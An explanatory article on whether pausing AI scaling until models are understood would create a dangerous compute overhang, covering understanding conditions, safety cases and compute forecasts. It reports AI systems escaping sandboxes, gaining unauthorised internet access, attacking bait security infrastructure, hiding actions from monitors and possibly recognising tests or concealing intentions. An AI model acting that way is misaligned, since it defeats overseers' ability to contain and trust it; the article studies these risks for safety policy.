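# Compute overhang from pausing AI until models are understood

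## Pausing AI until models are understood, and the overhang objection

A compute overhang is the gap between the AI that developers have built and what they could quickly build with existing chips and methods. The idea comes up chiefly in disputes about pausing AI. Some researchers and campaigners want developers to stop training more powerful models until people understand the existing ones, and in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits of this kind. Critics answer that chips and methods would keep improving during a pause. When it ended, they say, developers would catch up in a rush, which would be more dangerous than steady progress. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023) is an early and clear statement of this objection, written for a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good.

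### Scaling, compute and takeoff

The models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values. To train one, a developer runs an algorithm that measures how well the network performs on a body of data, adjusts the values slightly to improve the score, and repeats this many times. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI, and it is measured in operations, which are single arithmetical steps on a chip. Scaling means making a model more capable by training it with more compute, more data or both. Capability follows a power law in training compute, as Belrose points out, so each further gain of a given size takes much more compute than the one before.

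Developers can also get more out of the same budget. In *Pause For Thought*, his account of the debate, Scott Alexander (2023) separates two ways this happens. Hardware progress makes chips faster and cheaper, so the same money buys more operations. Algorithmic progress provides cleverer ways to build and train models, so the same result takes fewer operations.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating much of AI research to far exceeding human experts. AI systems that do research can help design better AI systems, which then do the research better, and this loop could greatly speed up progress. Companies already treat takeoff as a practical matter. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that for 14 days after training any model that advances the state of the art, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable, according to Business Standard's *Is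 AI development outpacing human control?* (2026).

A takeoff can be both fast and smooth, as it would be if a new model came out every week, each a little better than the last. In a discontinuous takeoff, capability jumps far above the earlier trend. Belrose treats discontinuity as a matter of degree, and thinks that even a partly discontinuous takeoff is significantly riskier than a smooth one because mistakes are harder to correct. Developers correct mistakes by testing a model, noticing that it misbehaves, trying a fix, and repeating the process. When progress is gradual, they can also use well-tested models of the previous generation to help check the next. After a large jump, they have less time to do this, and the new model may be far more capable than all the systems they trust put together. Belrose attributes almost all of the risk of catastrophic misalignment, meaning disaster from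 an AI whose aims differ from those its makers intended, to discontinuous takeoffs.

### Bans, fixed pauses and conditional pauses

People who call for a pause can mean quite different things by it, and Alexander reports that participants in the 2023 debate disagreed even about what the word meant.

The best-known proposal for a pause of fixed length is the 2023 open letter of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, in which thousands of signatories asked AI companies to stop for six months. According to Alexander, the organisers of the debate could not find anyone to defend a plain six-month pause. Most people thought the companies would need more than six months to prepare for their next large training run anyway.

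An indefinite ban has no end date, but it may not last for ever. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, has demanded a moratorium on large training runs that is "indefinite and worldwide". Governments can also end up with an indefinite ban they didn't plan. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, gives the example of Germany, where the government announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident of 2011 and later made it part of a programme to close every nuclear plant. Other moratoriums ended soon, such as the voluntary one biologists adopted in 1974 on recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms. Barnett put the chance of an indefinite pause on AI at between 10 and 50 per cent, defining it as legal restrictions with no predictable expiry that delay the spread of advanced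 AI by more than ten years.

A conditional pause is a halt to scaling that starts or ends when a stated condition is met, rather than on a set date. It might start when a model can copy itself onto other computers and keep itself running there. What Alexander calls a regulatory pause ends once governments have set up an agency that examines the most advanced models for signs of danger. His "surgical" pause starts just before AI becomes dangerous and ends just before a less careful rival catches up, so a developer with a two-year lead could pause for slightly less than two years.

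Under this kind of pause, developers may scale further only once they can explain and predict a model's behaviour well enough to show that it is safe. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed something close to this on 22 November 2026. Developers would commit to common limits and stay below them until the ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone (The Straits Times, *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, 2026). He would measure the limits partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He gave no figure for the first limit and no starting date, but asked for an industry standard to cover both the first limit and what developers must achieve before they pass it (NDTV Profit, *'Perplexity'*, 2026). Among the weaknesses of the measure that he listed, step-by-step reasoning makes models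 drastically more capable but does not lower their perplexity (Mint, *Explained*, 2026), so capability could keep rising under such a limit unless other measurements detect it.

Actual decisions can combine a short fixed pause with a conditional extension. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company would delay pretraining, the first phase of training, for its next model. The delay is to last at least six weeks, and longer if he is dissatisfied with progress on safety and security, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* (2026).

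A pause that lasts until models are understood has no known end date, because it depends on a scientific result whose timing nobody can predict. The date also depends on how strict the standard is. Barnett considers a strict standard that requires companies to prove a new system is safe. The main worry is that an AI might hide its intentions even under close examination, and he sees no method that would rule this out. Without an extraordinary breakthrough in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), he expects nobody to meet such a standard in six months, and he doubts that anyone could in decades or perhaps even centuries. Developers might meet a looser standard much sooner, depending on which tests of understanding people accept.

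The pause may also end before the condition is met, because a government changes its mind, a rival outside the agreement catches up, or chips become so cheap that nobody can enforce limits on their use. "Release" covers all of these cases as well as an orderly decision to resume. Barnett adds that long pauses may be hard to end. If everyone can see that capability will jump after release, governments may extend the pause out of fear of the jump, and each extension makes the jump larger.

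### The objection in five premises

Belrose gave three reasons to expect harm from a pause. The overhang argument is part of the second, that a pause would make fast takeoff more likely. The other two are that safety researchers would have only weak models to study, and that capabilities work would move underground or to countries with looser rules. She was writing about government bans on training models beyond GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, but the overhang argument applies to any halt in scaling, including one that lasts until models are understood. The general argument has five premises.

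1. The inputs to AI keep improving during the pause. Most proposals restrict the training of large models and leave chip research alone, partly because the same chips serve video games, science and ordinary business. Belrose assumed that the performance a buyer gets per dollar would go on doubling every two and a half years, which makes a sixteenfold gain over a decade. Alexander adds algorithmic progress, which he thinks a pause would slow only slightly.

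2. Developers use the accumulated inputs quickly at release. Once the limit goes, every company can train on chips that did not exist when the pause began, and each has a commercial reason to do so before the others. Belrose grants that the size of the jump depends on how fast governments lift the pause. She expects them to do it hastily or haphazardly.

3. Takeoff is then faster than it would have been without the pause, and perhaps discontinuous. Progress that developers would have spread over the years of the pause arrives in a short time, and if AI is by then close to automating AI research, it arrives at the point where speed matters most.

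4. The added danger exceeds the safety gained from understanding. Researchers do learn something during the pause, and nobody in the dispute need deny it. Belrose's claim is comparative: a significant overhang would raise the risk of catastrophe by more than the extra research lowers it.

5. The resulting distribution of power is worse. A fast takeoff may leave immense power with whoever, or whatever, is ahead when it starts. The pause may also change who that is, since the companies that care most about safety are the likeliest to obey it.

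The second premise depends on the first, and the third on the second. If inputs don't accumulate during the pause, developers have nothing to use up when the pause ends, and if they use up the inputs slowly, takeoff is no faster. The fourth premise is a judgement about whether what researchers learn is worth a faster takeoff, so someone could accept the first three and still favour the pause. The fifth is partly independent of the others, because a developer who pauses while a rival carries on loses ground even if capability never jumps.

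All five compare a world with the pause to a world without it. Someone who makes the objection can agree that a pause would delay very powerful AI, and still hold that the rise in capabilities leading to it would be steeper than without a pause.

Distinguishing unipolar from multipolar outcomes helps make the fifth premise more exact. In a unipolar outcome, one actor, human or AI, holds decisive power after takeoff. Examples are a government whose AI systems could disable every other country's defences, or a single AI that no person or institution could overrule. In a multipolar outcome, several actors hold comparable power, such as three states with AI of similar strength. Belrose fears a takeoff that concentrates power in "one or a handful of AIs", which covers both outcomes. Critics who rely on the fifth premise may therefore be objecting to concentration itself or to the character of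 the actors who end up ahead. These objections are separate, because a pause could spread power more evenly but leave it in worse hands.

### Two moral views

"Danger" in the fourth premise and "worse" in the fifth both have to be judged by some standard, and writers on the long-term effects of AI do not all use the same one.

People who hold an extinction-focused view give priority to preventing human extinction and comparable permanent losses of humanity's future. If an AI killed everyone now alive, they would count both those deaths and the loss of all the generations that would have followed. A comparable loss need not kill anybody. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) describes "value extinction", in which some form of humanity survives but an AI directs the future by values that everyone alive today would consider worthless.

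People with suffering-focused views prioritize preventing suffering, especially the worst and largest amounts of it. Many of them would rather help a million existing people who are in pain than create ten million new, happy people. Sotala and Gloor trace such judgments to several convictions. Some people think that nobody loses anything by never having existed. Others think that no amount of happiness elsewhere can make up for torture, or that happiness is fundamentally the absence of suffering.

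An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond what has existed on Earth. For example, a civilisation might spread to many stars and run its economy on digital minds, a few of which are in agony for as long as they run. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds. In populations that large, the suffering of a tiny fraction would outweigh all the suffering in Earth's history, even if everybody else were content. Sotala and Gloor distinguish this case from a worse one, in which miserable lives outnumber happy ones at some point in time, and from the worst, in which they do so across all the lives that will ever exist. Classical utilitarians, who count happiness and suffering symmetrically, might accept either of the first two cases if it came with an even larger amount of happiness, but they would always reject the third.

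Extinction-focused writers also care about suffering, and most would count a future full of it as a catastrophe. Suffering-focused writers generally do not welcome extinction, if only because it would kill people who want to live. The two groups differ in which risk they put first, which matters only when reducing one conflicts with reducing the other. Sotala and Gloor recommend looking first for measures that reduce one risk without raising the other, since both groups can support those. The hard cases are measures that reduce one risk but raise the other, such as a pause after which humanity is more likely to survive, but under a single ruler who does not care what happens to digital minds.

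## What would count as understanding a model

The length of a pause, and so the size of any overhang, depends on the understanding condition, which is what developers must show before they may scale again. Under a weak condition, developers only have to predict how the model will behave on tests. Under a stronger one, they must also explain what inside the model causes that behaviour. A strict regulator could also demand a safety case, a complete written argument that the model is safe, and let scaling resume only when an outside assessor accepts it. Barnett had something close to this in mind when he doubted that anyone could meet a strict standard within decades.

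### Predicting behaviour on tests

To meet the weak version, developers write down predictions of how a model will behave in situations that were not in its training, then test it. They might forecast how often it will refuse to help with a cyberattack or exceed the permissions a user gave it. They pass if the forecasts are close to the results and the behaviour is acceptable.

AI companies already run tests of this kind. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes one that OpenAI built while preparing to release a model called Astra. Engineers gave models very hard hacking tasks and left security infrastructure within reach as bait, to see whether a model would attack the infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, attacked it in 56 per cent of runs with its usual safeguards off, while Astra never did.

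That is encouraging. Astra may be disposed to stay within its limits, but it may instead have recognised the bait as a test. In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, Evan Hubinger (2023) argued that behavioural tests are a poor way to tell these apart once models are capable enough to deceive. The tester then faces a skilled adversary, and catching deception could be harder than training a model that doesn't deceive. He also feared that if passing such tests came to be equated with safety, companies would have little reason to work on deception.

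In *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), Hubinger explains why he has no such objection to behavioural tests of capability. Developers can train a model further on the task being tested, which rewards it for showing everything it can do. But training does not penalise a model for pretending to have good aims, because it gets the same score as a model that really has them.

Accurate forecasts of a model's behavior are limited evidence that developers understand it. Developers could make such forecasts by training a second, similar model and watching what it does, without understanding either model. They also cannot test the case they care about most. Hubinger alludes to RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody has factored it. A model could behave well until it saw the factors, which no tester can supply, and then act against its developers.

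Tests also miss failures that need not involve deception. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports that staff using a new model internally for long tasks saw it fail in ways that no existing test had captured. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training and monitoring, and restored limited access. This was a sensible response, but tests built this way cover failures that people have already seen.

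Developers can usually pass a fixed list of tests eventually by retraining the model until it does well on them. If the condition covers every situation the model could meet, they may never pass. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it can be hard to be sure how AI systems will act as they enter environments increasingly unlike those they trained in, among other AIs that also keep changing.

### Explaining the internal causes

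Hubinger proposed understanding-based evaluations as an alternative. Assessors ask the developer what sort of model the training produced and why, and they check the developer's reasons for believing it safe. The more capable the model, the more the developer has to explain. Hubinger did not want to prescribe a method, partly because better ones may come along, but any method would have to yield enough understanding to catch dangerous failures. He admitted that nobody knew how to prove such understanding, and he was not sure anyone had yet achieved it for any model.

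Interpretability is the most direct route to understanding a model. Researchers look for the parts of a network that represent a concept, and for the steps by which those parts produce an answer. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) describes a simple case, in which a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Its representation of Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with the one for "capital" to produce Austin. Researchers can check such explanations by altering the parts involved. When Anthropic's researchers amplified one model's representation of the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

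To meet this version of the condition, developers would need explanations of the same kind for the behaviour that matters to safety. For Astra, they would have to find out why the model left the bait alone. If they found that it did so because it had represented the situation as a test, the model would fail despite its perfect score.

An explanation can pass a check without being any good. In causal scrubbing, researchers disturb the parts of a network that an explanation treats as irrelevant and see whether the behaviour stays the same. Hubinger points out that a developer could pass this check by claiming that every part of the model matters to everything it does, which explains nothing but leaves nothing to disturb. A commenter from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied that its researchers were experimenting with penalties for large explanations. They also required that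 an adversary be unable to change the result much by restoring parts the explanation had left out. These measures count against the trivial explanation, but an explanation may still hold on ordinary data and fail in the rare case where the model is dangerous. Hubinger therefore wanted worst-case guarantees, which are much harder to give than average-case ones.

Hubinger also floated two further kinds of evidence. One is correcting a model's failure only by removing training data, which would suggest that the developer knows what the model learns from each piece. Retraining a leading model each time would be far too expensive, so someone would have to find an approximation. The other is requiring companies to explain every failure after it happens. He thought this might be enough if takeoff is slow, because early failures would then be survivable. But according to the overhang objection, a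 pause could end in a sudden jump, which would remove the slow takeoff this idea depends on.

### How much of a model researchers can explain

Amodei's essay, published in April 2025, is optimistic about the field, but its figures imply that researchers had identified at most about 3 per cent of the concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. They had found more than 30 million features in it, meaning combinations of artificial neurons that correspond to recognisable concepts. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more.

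The share of a model's behaviour that researchers could explain is a different quantity, and Amodei gave no figure for it. Some concepts matter far more than others, and a researcher who knows that a model represents "deception" still doesn't know when the model uses the concept or what for. To find out, researchers need to trace circuits, the chains of features that lead from a question to an answer. They had traced only a small number, by hand, and Amodei expected a single model to contain millions.

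He had some evidence that the tools were useful before they were complete. Anthropic had one team plant a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and asked other teams to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is a fair test of diagnosis, but certifying a model as safe is harder, because a developer who wants to end a pause has to show that there is no flaw, while these teams knew there was one to find.

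Amodei gave different dates for two standards. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. He would "bet strongly" on a reliable scan for even very advanced AI, comparable to an MRI scan in medicine, within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He feared that this would be too late, since he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He also opposed making such scans compulsory at that stage because it wasn't clear what a law should require companies to do, an objection that anyone who wants to make understanding a legal condition has to answer.

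By August 2026 developers were making practical use of their models' internal activity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring that begins with detectors, which inspect a model's internal activity at every token (roughly a word or part of a word) it produces. If the detectors pick up something suspicious, more sophisticated automated systems examine the model's reasoning and actions. The monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing required for the activity it covers. But a detector can flag activity without anyone knowing what caused it, so this is better evidence of progress in catching bad behaviour than in explaining it.

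### A safety case that an outsider accepts

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long used them. For an AI model, the argument might be that the model has no tendency to break out of its test environment, that the environment would hold if it tried, and that monitors would stop it if the environment failed. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the assessor looks for gaps in the evidence and in the reasoning that connects it.

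A developer could make a safety case without understanding the model, by arguing only that its containment is strong. Requiring a safety case becomes the strongest version of the understanding condition only if the assessor also insists on an explanation of the model's behaviour. Some pause advocates would want this explanation, because containment that works for today's model may not work for the next one.

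OpenAI has adopted part of the idea. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), which the company published on 28 September, proposed that developers produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. Full safety cases remain an "aspirational north star", and OpenAI doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unforeseen complexity. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, as The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026). They also recommend that developers track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and set thresholds at which this recognition blocks further progress.

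According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, several of OpenAI's own senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review each case, and any of them could veto the run. The veto is a real safeguard, but the reviewers all work for a company that loses ground to its rivals while the run waits. That pressure could lead them to accept a weak case in good faith.

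An outside assessor has less reason to be lenient but depends on the company for evidence. In October 2026 Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. The two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

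A cautious assessor may also never accept that models are understood. If each generation of models has abilities the last one lacked, evidence from the old generation never fully settles whether the new one is understood, and the assessor can always ask for more. Under this version of the condition, the length of the pause depends as much on how much doubt the assessor will tolerate as on what researchers discover.

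### Blocking companies until they understand

In October 2023 Hubinger, by then a researcher at Anthropic, made his evaluations part of a plan for limiting scaling. Companies would promise to stop scaling when a model reached a specified level of capability, and to resume only when they met specified safety and security targets. Governments would later turn these promises into law. At first, developers would only have to show that a model was too weak to take over. Once a model might be able to take over, its developer would have to pass an understanding-based evaluation, and any developer that couldn't pass would be blocked from scaling until somebody solved interpretability. Hubinger thought the block would be useful because it would push companies to move money and people from scaling to interpretability.

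He presented this as a better way to pause. He argued that people who call for a pause presumably have some condition in mind for ending it, so they should campaign for that condition. Companies would also find it easier to agree to limits on models they hadn't yet built.

A defender of the Future of Life Institute's letter replied that nobody should presume the pause will end. Developers may find that they cannot make the next generation safe, in which case they should not build it. A company that pauses until it believes its own model is safe also faces the competitive pressure that drives scaling now. The defender therefore wanted developers to stay paused unless they could show outside organisations that scaling is safe.

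Hubinger's plan can accommodate much of this. He too wanted governments to impose the condition, and he said a full stop would amount to setting thresholds that nobody can meet. The main remaining disagreement is over when to stop. Hubinger would let companies scale until tests show danger, which requires good tests. Another critic objected that people unpredictably find new ways to get more out of a finished model, as they did with step-by-step reasoning, so a model might pass the danger threshold unnoticed. Hubinger conceded that he had probably overstated how reliable capability tests are, but he thought the problem was manageable.

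The timing of the stop also affects the overhang. Companies may have to wait longer for interpretability to mature if they stop immediately than if they stop only at the threshold. But if they stop at the threshold, any jump in capability when the pause ends starts from a model that is already close to dangerous.

### The pauses of 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused parts of development over safety. In July, OpenAI agents working on a hacking test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Separately, OpenAI had found signs that Astra might be able to attack well-defended systems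 without human help, a level of ability classed as "Critical" under OpenAI's rules.

The rules in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) are a mild form of conditional pause. A model that reaches the Critical level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, even during development. An internal group advises the company's leaders, who decide what is sufficient.

Before restarting the large training run, OpenAI wanted to observe smaller ones, check its safeguards and gather more evidence that its models behave as intended. It restarted the run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the pause as a good sign. She sees the aim as giving developers enough time to reach a reasonable safety standard, with no fixed delay, as Axios reports in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

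A second halt followed within weeks. On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a faulty network setting to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). To test its repairs, the company set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. Some escaped and reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no easy way for agents to escape while hiding from the monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (2026).

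OpenAI had written in August that its ability to understand, align and secure its models must stay ahead of their capabilities. But its published terms for resuming mostly concerned security and behaviour, and it did not require an explanation of why a model acts as it does before either restart. This partly explains why the halts lasted only days or weeks. They are good evidence that a company can stop and restart, but they provide little evidence of how long a pause would last under a stronger condition.

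Anthropic's delay to its next model, which Amodei announced on 30 November, is also loosely defined, since it can run past January if he is dissatisfied. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller research projects are continuing and that the company is moving more than a hundred people to safety, security and related work. Amodei calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable. But *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (WPXI, 2026) reports that he wants legislation to block the training or deployment of models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match. Such a law would impose a pause on any company that fell behind on safety.

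OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies should prove they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass an agreed level of capability. For the first level, the criteria would focus on whether people can monitor what the models do, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a report in Greek. Monitoring a model is easier than explaining it, so developers could probably meet these criteria sooner than ones that required explanation. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

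### One model under two conditions

Suppose that a developer finishes training a model in January 2027 and may not scale further until it meets the condition.

Under the weak version, a separate team writes 500 test situations. The developer must forecast the model's behaviour in them to within a few percentage points, and the model must never try to escape. The model fails the first round, so the developer retrains it and the team writes 500 new situations. The model passes after two more rounds. Each round takes about two months, so the pause lasts about six months.

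Under the strong version, the developer must also explain the model's good behaviour in terms of its internal workings, including in situations that testers cannot stage, and an outside assessor must agree. That would require something like the reliable scan that Amodei hoped for. If his bet is right, the scan will arrive between April 2030 and April 2035, and the pause will last between three and eight years. The assessor might instead accept Anthropic's 2027 goal of tools that detect most problems, and the pause could then end within a year. But a strict assessor would worry that the problems such tools miss are the ones a model is hiding. Amodei also assumed that scaling would continue, and a pause might speed up or slow down the research.

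Under the weak version, the developer can scale up after six months without knowing whether the model behaves well only because it recognises tests. The strong version gives researchers a chance to find out, but chips keep improving while they work. If performance per dollar doubles every two and a half years, as Belrose assumed, the same money buys about 15 per cent more operations after six months, about two and a half times as many after three and a quarter years, and about ten times as many after eight and a quarter years.

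## What builds up during a pause

The objection's first premise is that the inputs to AI keep improving while developers hold back from larger training runs. Four things could build up in that time: installed chips, better and cheaper chips, algorithmic improvements, and unspent resources such as money, data and staff. A pause affects each of these differently, but some people who cite the objection add them together without accounting for the differences.

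*Cruxes for overhang*, an essay from AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, measures overhang in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training compute. Better algorithms can be measured on the same scale using effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by the gain in efficiency. A developer with three times the chips, and methods that get the same result from half the operations, has six times the effective compute. A doubling is about 0.3 orders of magnitude, and a hundredfold increase is two.

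### Installed chips

*AI chip production*, by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates from sales records that the total computing capacity of the world's AI chips has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

A halt to larger training runs does not directly stop the growth in AI compute, because the same chips also run finished models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably account for less than half of the world total. The rest goes to customers who would not have to stop buying chips. They include smaller developers and those who run the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media, or models for images,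 biology and robotics.

Some overhang exists even without a pause. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it ran them all at a third of their peak speed for 100 days, they would perform about 5 × 10^27 operations. That is ten times as many as xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of findings, which used about 5 × 10^26. OpenAI needs most of its chips for customers and experiments, so it doesn't do this. The objection should therefore be based only on what the pause adds to this gap.

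### Cheaper and better chips

Chips become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, as Belrose assumes, a gain of only about a tenth of an order of magnitude. A halt to larger training runs does not affect chip design unless governments also restrict chip production, but developers benefit only from the new chips they buy.

The 3.3-fold annual growth in capacity already includes this 30 per cent, so multiplying the two would count it twice. Dividing 3.3 by 1.3 leaves growth of about 2.5 times a year from buying more chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written to support a scenario about superhuman AI, makes the same split but with slower overall growth, with 1.65 times a year coming from producing more chips and 1.35 times from better ones.

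### Algorithmic improvements

Algorithmic progress is the largest and least certain part of what builds up during a pause. Researchers usually measure it by how much the compute needed to train a model to a given capability falls each year. Recent estimates range from about twofold to sixtyfold.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 standard tests into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability, C, depends on its training compute, F, as follows:

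C = k log F + b

Here k measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three of Meta's Llama families, since models in the same family share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

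The estimates come from only three model families. Their central values for algorithmic progress were factors of 4, 5 and 20 a year, and the full range ran from 1 (no progress) to 50. The families differ less when progress is measured directly in capability, because extra compute added the least capability in the family with the highest estimate. With training compute held fixed, better algorithms would add about 0.3 units of capability a year (range 0.1 to 0.5), compared with the 0.55 units a year that the best models have been gaining in total. On these figures, a developer that could use better methods but could not train larger models would keep improving at about half the usual speed.

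How much of this accumulates depends on what the pause forbids. If it limits only the size of training runs, developers can use each improvement to train a better model of the permitted size. Capability then rises during the pause, leaving less of the gain for when the pause ends. If the pause also forbids more capable models, however developers train them, the improvements accumulate unused.

The highest estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. For each level of capability, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025) fits a line through the models that had reached that level with the least compute so far. A weighted average of the lines gave 60 times a year, and the median gave 16. The overall forecast for the following year was 20 times, with an 80 per cent interval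 from 2 to 200.

These figures probably overstate the overhang. Catch-up progress is how quickly developers become able to match an existing level of capability with less compute, while the overhang depends on how far they could push the best model. The two can differ a great deal because of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of an earlier model, BERT, with 3 per cent of its training compute. But distilling existing models doesn't give a developer a more capable model than the best it already has. A commenter on the full version of MIRI's post also thought the figures were reasonable for the fall in compute needed to get good test scores, but too high for catch-up algorithmic progress.

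Trend lines fitted to so few models can also give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. A trend line through those two models would imply a fivefold efficiency gain every month, or more than 200-millionfold in a year.

Other estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three between 3 and 4 times a year, including Amodei's guess of about 4. The Epoch AI piece reviews the literature, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", and puts the rate at around 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. MIRI's interval also starts at 2.

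### Money, data and staff

A developer barred from training larger models can save the money it would have spent on them and, when the pause ends, use it to rent a bigger share of the world's chips. OpenAI had access to about 10 to 15 per cent of operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If it rented every other chip in the world, its compute would rise by a factor of seven to ten, so savings can add at most a factor of ten, and only once. A doubling seems more realistic, since rivals would be bidding for the same chips.

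Developers can keep collecting and cleaning data during a halt, because they can test its quality on small models. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han trained small models on every combination of the public training methods and datasets that represented each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Most of the datasets were selections from the same crawl of the web, which is finite. Synthetic data, which AI models generate, might extend it, but the experiment did not test this. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow rapid AI progress without stopping it.

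Most estimates of algorithmic efficiency already include better data, so it would be wrong to count the same improvement again here.

Staff are harder to retain through a pause. Fast progress helps a company recruit and keep researchers, as AI Impacts points out, so some would presumably leave during a long pause. Developers also learn from each training run how to carry out a larger one, and a pause stops that learning completely.

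### A one-year pause and a three-year pause

Suppose a halt changes none of these rates, and developers use none of the improvements until it ends. In the low case, the number of chips grows as in the AI 2027 forecast, algorithms improve twofold a year, and savings add nothing. In the high case, the number of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, algorithms improve 20-fold a year, the rate MIRI expected, and savings double the developer's share of the world's chips.

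| | One year, low | One year, high | Three years, low | Three years, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.65 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 15.6 |
| Better chips | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Algorithms | 2 | 20 | 8 | 8,000 |
| Savings | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **Effective compute, all multiplied** | **4.3** | **130** | **79** | **550,000** |
| **In factors of ten** | **0.6** | **2.1** | **1.9** | **5.7** |

The factors multiply, so moderate yearly rates produce large totals. After three years, the high estimate of the total is about 7,000 times the low one, and differing estimates of algorithmic progress account for a factor of 1,000 of that. Any single figure for the overhang therefore depends mostly on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress.

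A 550,000-fold increase in effective compute would bring a much less dramatic gain in capability. On Ho and colleagues' average figures, a tenfold increase corresponds to about eight months of recent progress. A three-year pause would then leave about 16 months of progress waiting in the low case. In the high case it would leave about four years, or about three with the lower value of k that goes with their fastest estimate of algorithmic progress. These estimates don't cover how quickly developers could catch up.

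### Would investors keep paying for chips?

The table assumes that people keep buying chips as they would have without a pause. But they buy chips partly because they expect better models. AI Impacts describes a loop in which progress, and the promise of more, attracts investment that funds further progress. If governments forbid larger models, investors may decide that they have enough chips.

They already have reason to be nervous. AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year and takes up most of the operating profits of the leading data-centre builders, according to Epoch AI. Once a leading developer can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year to keep that developer's compute growing fourfold annually. Growth in compute may therefore slow within a few years even without a pause. This makes the high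 case in the table less likely, but it would also slow the progress made without a pause.

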